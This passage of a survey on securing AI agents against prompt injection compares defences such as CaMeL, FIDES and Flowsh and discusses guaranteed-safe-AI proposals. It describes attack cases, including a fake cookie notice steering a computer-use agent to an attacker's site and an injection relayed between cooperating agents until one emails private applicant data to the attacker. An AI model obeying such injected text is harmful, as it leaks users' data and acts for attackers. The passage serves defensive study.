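| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, for example, only yes or no | Give a false answer about its own document |
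| Dual model | A model without tools reads the data, and the planner handles the results unseen | Corrupt those results |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a whole program, as in CaMeL | Corrupt results and steer between branches |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Affect the action, but not the wording of the answer |

### Newer systems

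Today's coding agents mostly ask for permission or run inside a sandbox with fixed limits, according to Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) in *Flowsh*. They cite Anthropic's report that users of its agent Claude Code approve about 93% of permission requests and pay less attention as requests accumulate. Their system, Flowsh, applies labels to an agent's command line. It monitors which files and websites each command reads, holds back file changes until a policy check, and blocks forbidden network requests before they leave the computer.

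The test of Flowsh was unusually strict because it gave the attacker full control of the model's output as soon as an injection reached the model. With nobody available to approve exceptions, all 51 attacks succeeded against an unrestricted agent and none of 40 succeeded against Flowsh. The completion rate on ordinary office tasks fell from 94.1% to 58.8%. Flowsh completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data, but only 6 of the 27 that combined untrusted and private data. With an ideal approver, it completed 88.2% of tasks and asked for approval 1.2 times per completed task, compared with 6.7 for the unrestricted agent. Flowsh took 17% to 34% longer.

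Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because the planner can't see the screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had CaMeL write plans with about 40 branches to cover what might appear on it. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence, the protected version completed 31 at the first attempt and 62 within five attempts. It used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it sends the planner the full history at every step. The attacker could still exploit a planned branch. When a plan included closing cookie notices, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice got the agent to click through to the attacker's site.

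Guaranteeing the security of each agent also doesn't guarantee the security of a team. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three CaMeL agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. An injection in the database passed safely through the first two agents as data. The coordinating agent then pasted the summary into its instructions to the messaging agent, whose planner treated the whole text as a trusted request and emailed the data to the attacker. The remedy is to send instructions and data through separate channels and have the interpreter keep them apart. With this change, no attack succeeded on any of the five models.

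### What the guarantee leaves open

None of these systems ensures that the text an agent produces is true. An injected document can make the quarantined model omit a warning or invent a figure. Tallam and Miller point out that a summary can also repeat a hidden instruction to forward a file, and the user may then forward the file themselves.

The policies can be wrong. A policy that lets any colleague read the calendar allows a leak to any colleague, even though the proof still holds. Large organisations may need policies for hundreds of tools, and Tallam and Miller expect those policies to become inconsistent. Asking a person about doubtful cases helps only if that person reads the question, but the Flowsh tests use an ideal approver who never makes a mistake.

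CaMeL also trusts the user, so its guarantee doesn't cover jailbreaks or an attacker's text that the user pastes into the request. If the user asks for something harmful, the privileged model plans it unless its training or a filter prevents this.

The hardest gap to close is in tasks whose plan must come from untrusted data, such as "do everything on my to-do list" when other people can add items. Costa and colleagues classify more than 40% of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks as dependent on data in this way. A narrow channel between the untrusted data and the planner solves some of them. For example, if the agent should add a meeting only when an email requests one, FIDES can let the quarantined model answer yes or no and show the planner only that answer. An attacker can force a false "yes" but can't fit a new instruction into one bit. But when the user wants the agent to follow whatever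 a document asks, the defence has to block what the user requested.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and others, makes the much broader proposal that AI systems should have a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a proof, or a comparable assurance, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

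CaMeL is close to a miniature version of this proposal. Its world consists of tool calls and labelled data, its specification is the policy, and the interpreter enforces that policy. This is manageable because a developer knows exactly what it means to send an email to someone. The main objection to the wider proposal is that most of the difficulty lies in the world model and specification. To prove that an agent will not harm anyone, someone must define harm precisely and predict the effects of actions that nobody has tried. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe, because errors in its observations, memory or predictions can lead to unsafe decisions. A system that searches for the best plan may select plans that look safe only because the model is wrong about them, much as PGD finds inputs on which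 a classifier fails.

Dalrymple and others answer that the world model need not be complete. The detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system will operate, and it can allow for more outcomes than are possible, as a convex relaxation does. The drawback is also similar, since a model that is too cautious rules out useful actions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) adds that agents can learn world models with measurable error and refine them as they work. These replies are most convincing for confined settings such as aircraft collision avoidance, where a few numbers describe the situation and engineers can state what must never happen. For a general-purpose assistant, neither reply supplies a formula for when an answer is harmful, which certificates against jailbreaks also lack.
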